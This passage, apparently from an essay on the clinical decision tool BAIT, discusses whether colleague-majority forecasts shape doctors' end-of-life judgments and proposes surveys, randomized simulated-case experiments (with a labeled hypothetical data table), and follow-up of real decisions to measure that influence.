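O'Neill and colleagues distinguish on-the-spot assistance from preparatory assistance, which a person gets before facing the decision. Software could give users practice cases like those they are likely to face, or show them patterns in their judgments so that they can decide whether they endorse those patterns. With BAIT, doctors could judge invented patients, compare their weights with their colleagues', argue about the differences, and then treat real patients without a forecast.

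Using the tool only in training protects users better than any change to the display. The doctor has no figure to defer to at the bedside, and a manager can't find one in the patient's record afterwards. The drawbacks are that she gets no help from the tool during the decision, and the department has to find time for training. What she learns in training can still shift her later judgments, but she will have had a chance to argue about it first.

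Yildiz interviewed Deloitte consultants who had worked with a BAIT model for deciding which public tenders to pursue. They valued having to put numbers on their criteria, some of which they had never consciously considered. They were more worried about using the model regularly, because they thought experts develop a feel for their industry by making decisions without a model.

A department could also use the model to audit past decisions. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) suggests that software could calculate measures of fairness and report them for people to reflect on. For example, the department might find that doctors more often rate poorer parents as having weak parental capacities. But the chapter warns that people may lose interest in reflection if they rarely need it, which could happen with a decision that arises about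 nine times a year.

### Why feeling autonomous is not enough

A hospital could find out whether a tool has become normative by asking the people who use it. Yildiz's 2021 survey of BAIT users did something similar, asking them to rate statements such as "I consider the advice of the Councyl model to be non-binding" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ratings averaged about 3.85 for statements about their experience of BAIT and about 4.4 for statements about how important such autonomy was.

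Only 11 people responded to the survey, about a quarter of those invited. All the invited experts had taken part in BAIT's choice experiments, so their judgments had gone into the models. The Amsterdam hospital in the survey had not yet made its model part of its routine work, so doctors there could only imagine what that would be like.

A larger survey of regular users would be better, but it still couldn't show that their judgment was unaffected. One of the survey's statements was "When I use the Councyl model, I feel limited in making my choice". A doctor who disagrees with the forecast and follows it out of fear would probably agree with this statement, but one whose own view has moved towards the forecast would not, because she is doing what she now thinks is right and may not have noticed the change. The survey is therefore better at detecting a forecast that is normative by expectation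 than one that is normative in effect.

### Varying the percentage

A more direct test is to give doctors matched cases, some with a forecast and some without, and compare their judgments. Researchers should choose at random which cases include a forecast, because doctors who choose to consult one may already be less sure. They can also vary the percentage shown for the same patient to measure how much the figure itself matters. They should use only simulated cases for this, since a false figure about a real patient could lead to a death, and they should explain the deception afterwards.

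In a hypothetical experiment, 300 doctors read about the same patient, and each sees one of three displays. They first say anonymously whether withdrawing life support would be right, then say what they would order if their department were going to review the decision.

| Display (invented data) | Think withdrawal is right | Would order withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 45 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
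| "30% of colleagues would withdraw" | 38 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| "80% of colleagues would withdraw" | 58 of 100 | 72 of 100 |

When doctors see the higher percentage instead of the lower one, their judgments of what is right shift by 20 points, plus or minus about 14, so the forecast is in effect a moral standard for them. Their orders shift by 42 points, so some doctors would order something they don't think is right, probably because they expect to have to defend the decision. The researchers could check this by telling another group that nobody will review the decision.

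Few hospitals have 300 doctors who make such decisions. With 36 doctors split into two groups, the margin of error would be about 32 points, too large to detect a 20-point shift. If each of the 36 judged 20 patients, with the percentages varied at random, the margin would fall to about 7 points. This assumes that the 720 judgments are independent, which is somewhat optimistic because a doctor's answers tend to be similar.

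Doctors whose decisions shift toward the forecast may still be deliberating, because they may have good reason to take their colleagues' views seriously. To check, the researchers could add an important fact that the form leaves out, such as an illness from which people recover unusually often. Doctors who are still deliberating should give the forecast less weight for that patient. The researchers could use the same test to compare the protective designs, for example by having half the doctors decide before they see the forecast.

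People's answers in a simulation may also differ from what they do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* found that neither kind of advice changed behaviour when participants' choices carried real rewards. The hospital therefore has to look at actual decisions too.

### Following real decisions over time

Before introducing the tool, a hospital could run it for some months without showing anyone its forecasts. This would show how often doctors depart from the majority when they don't know what the majority would decide. In Groningen, the local model matched 85% of decisions that doctors had made without it. If agreement rose to 97% once doctors could see the forecasts, the forecasts would probably be changing decisions, unless the cases had also become easier.

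The hospital should also record which doctors have to explain their decisions, and whether those decisions followed the forecast. If a department asks for written reasons for nine in ten decisions that depart from the forecast but only one in ten that agree with it, the forecast is a norm that doctors are expected to follow, even if no written rule requires it. The norm may bind some doctors more than others, for instance if trainees have to justify departures and senior specialists don't.

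Case notes can provide evidence about deliberation. Someone who doesn't know whether the doctor saw a forecast could check them for facts about the patient, objections from colleagues and options the team rejected. If doctors record fewer of these after the tool arrives, and more often cite only the percentage, deliberation has probably suffered. But a note that doesn't mention the forecast is weak evidence that the forecast had no influence. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, only 32% of the written explanations from people who had seen just the split mentioned it. Doctors may also add reasons for readers of the notes.

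Finally, the hospital could test its doctors' unaided judgment on a set of invented patients before introducing the tool and again after six months or a year of use. Teng and colleagues followed up with their participants after 14 days, which is long enough to see whether one conversation has a lasting effect but probably too short to detect a loss of skill. Doctors at a hospital without the tool should take the same tests, because people's answers change over time anyway. If the users' answers move closer to the forecasts than the other doctors' answers do, the tool is influencing their judgment even when they aren't using it.
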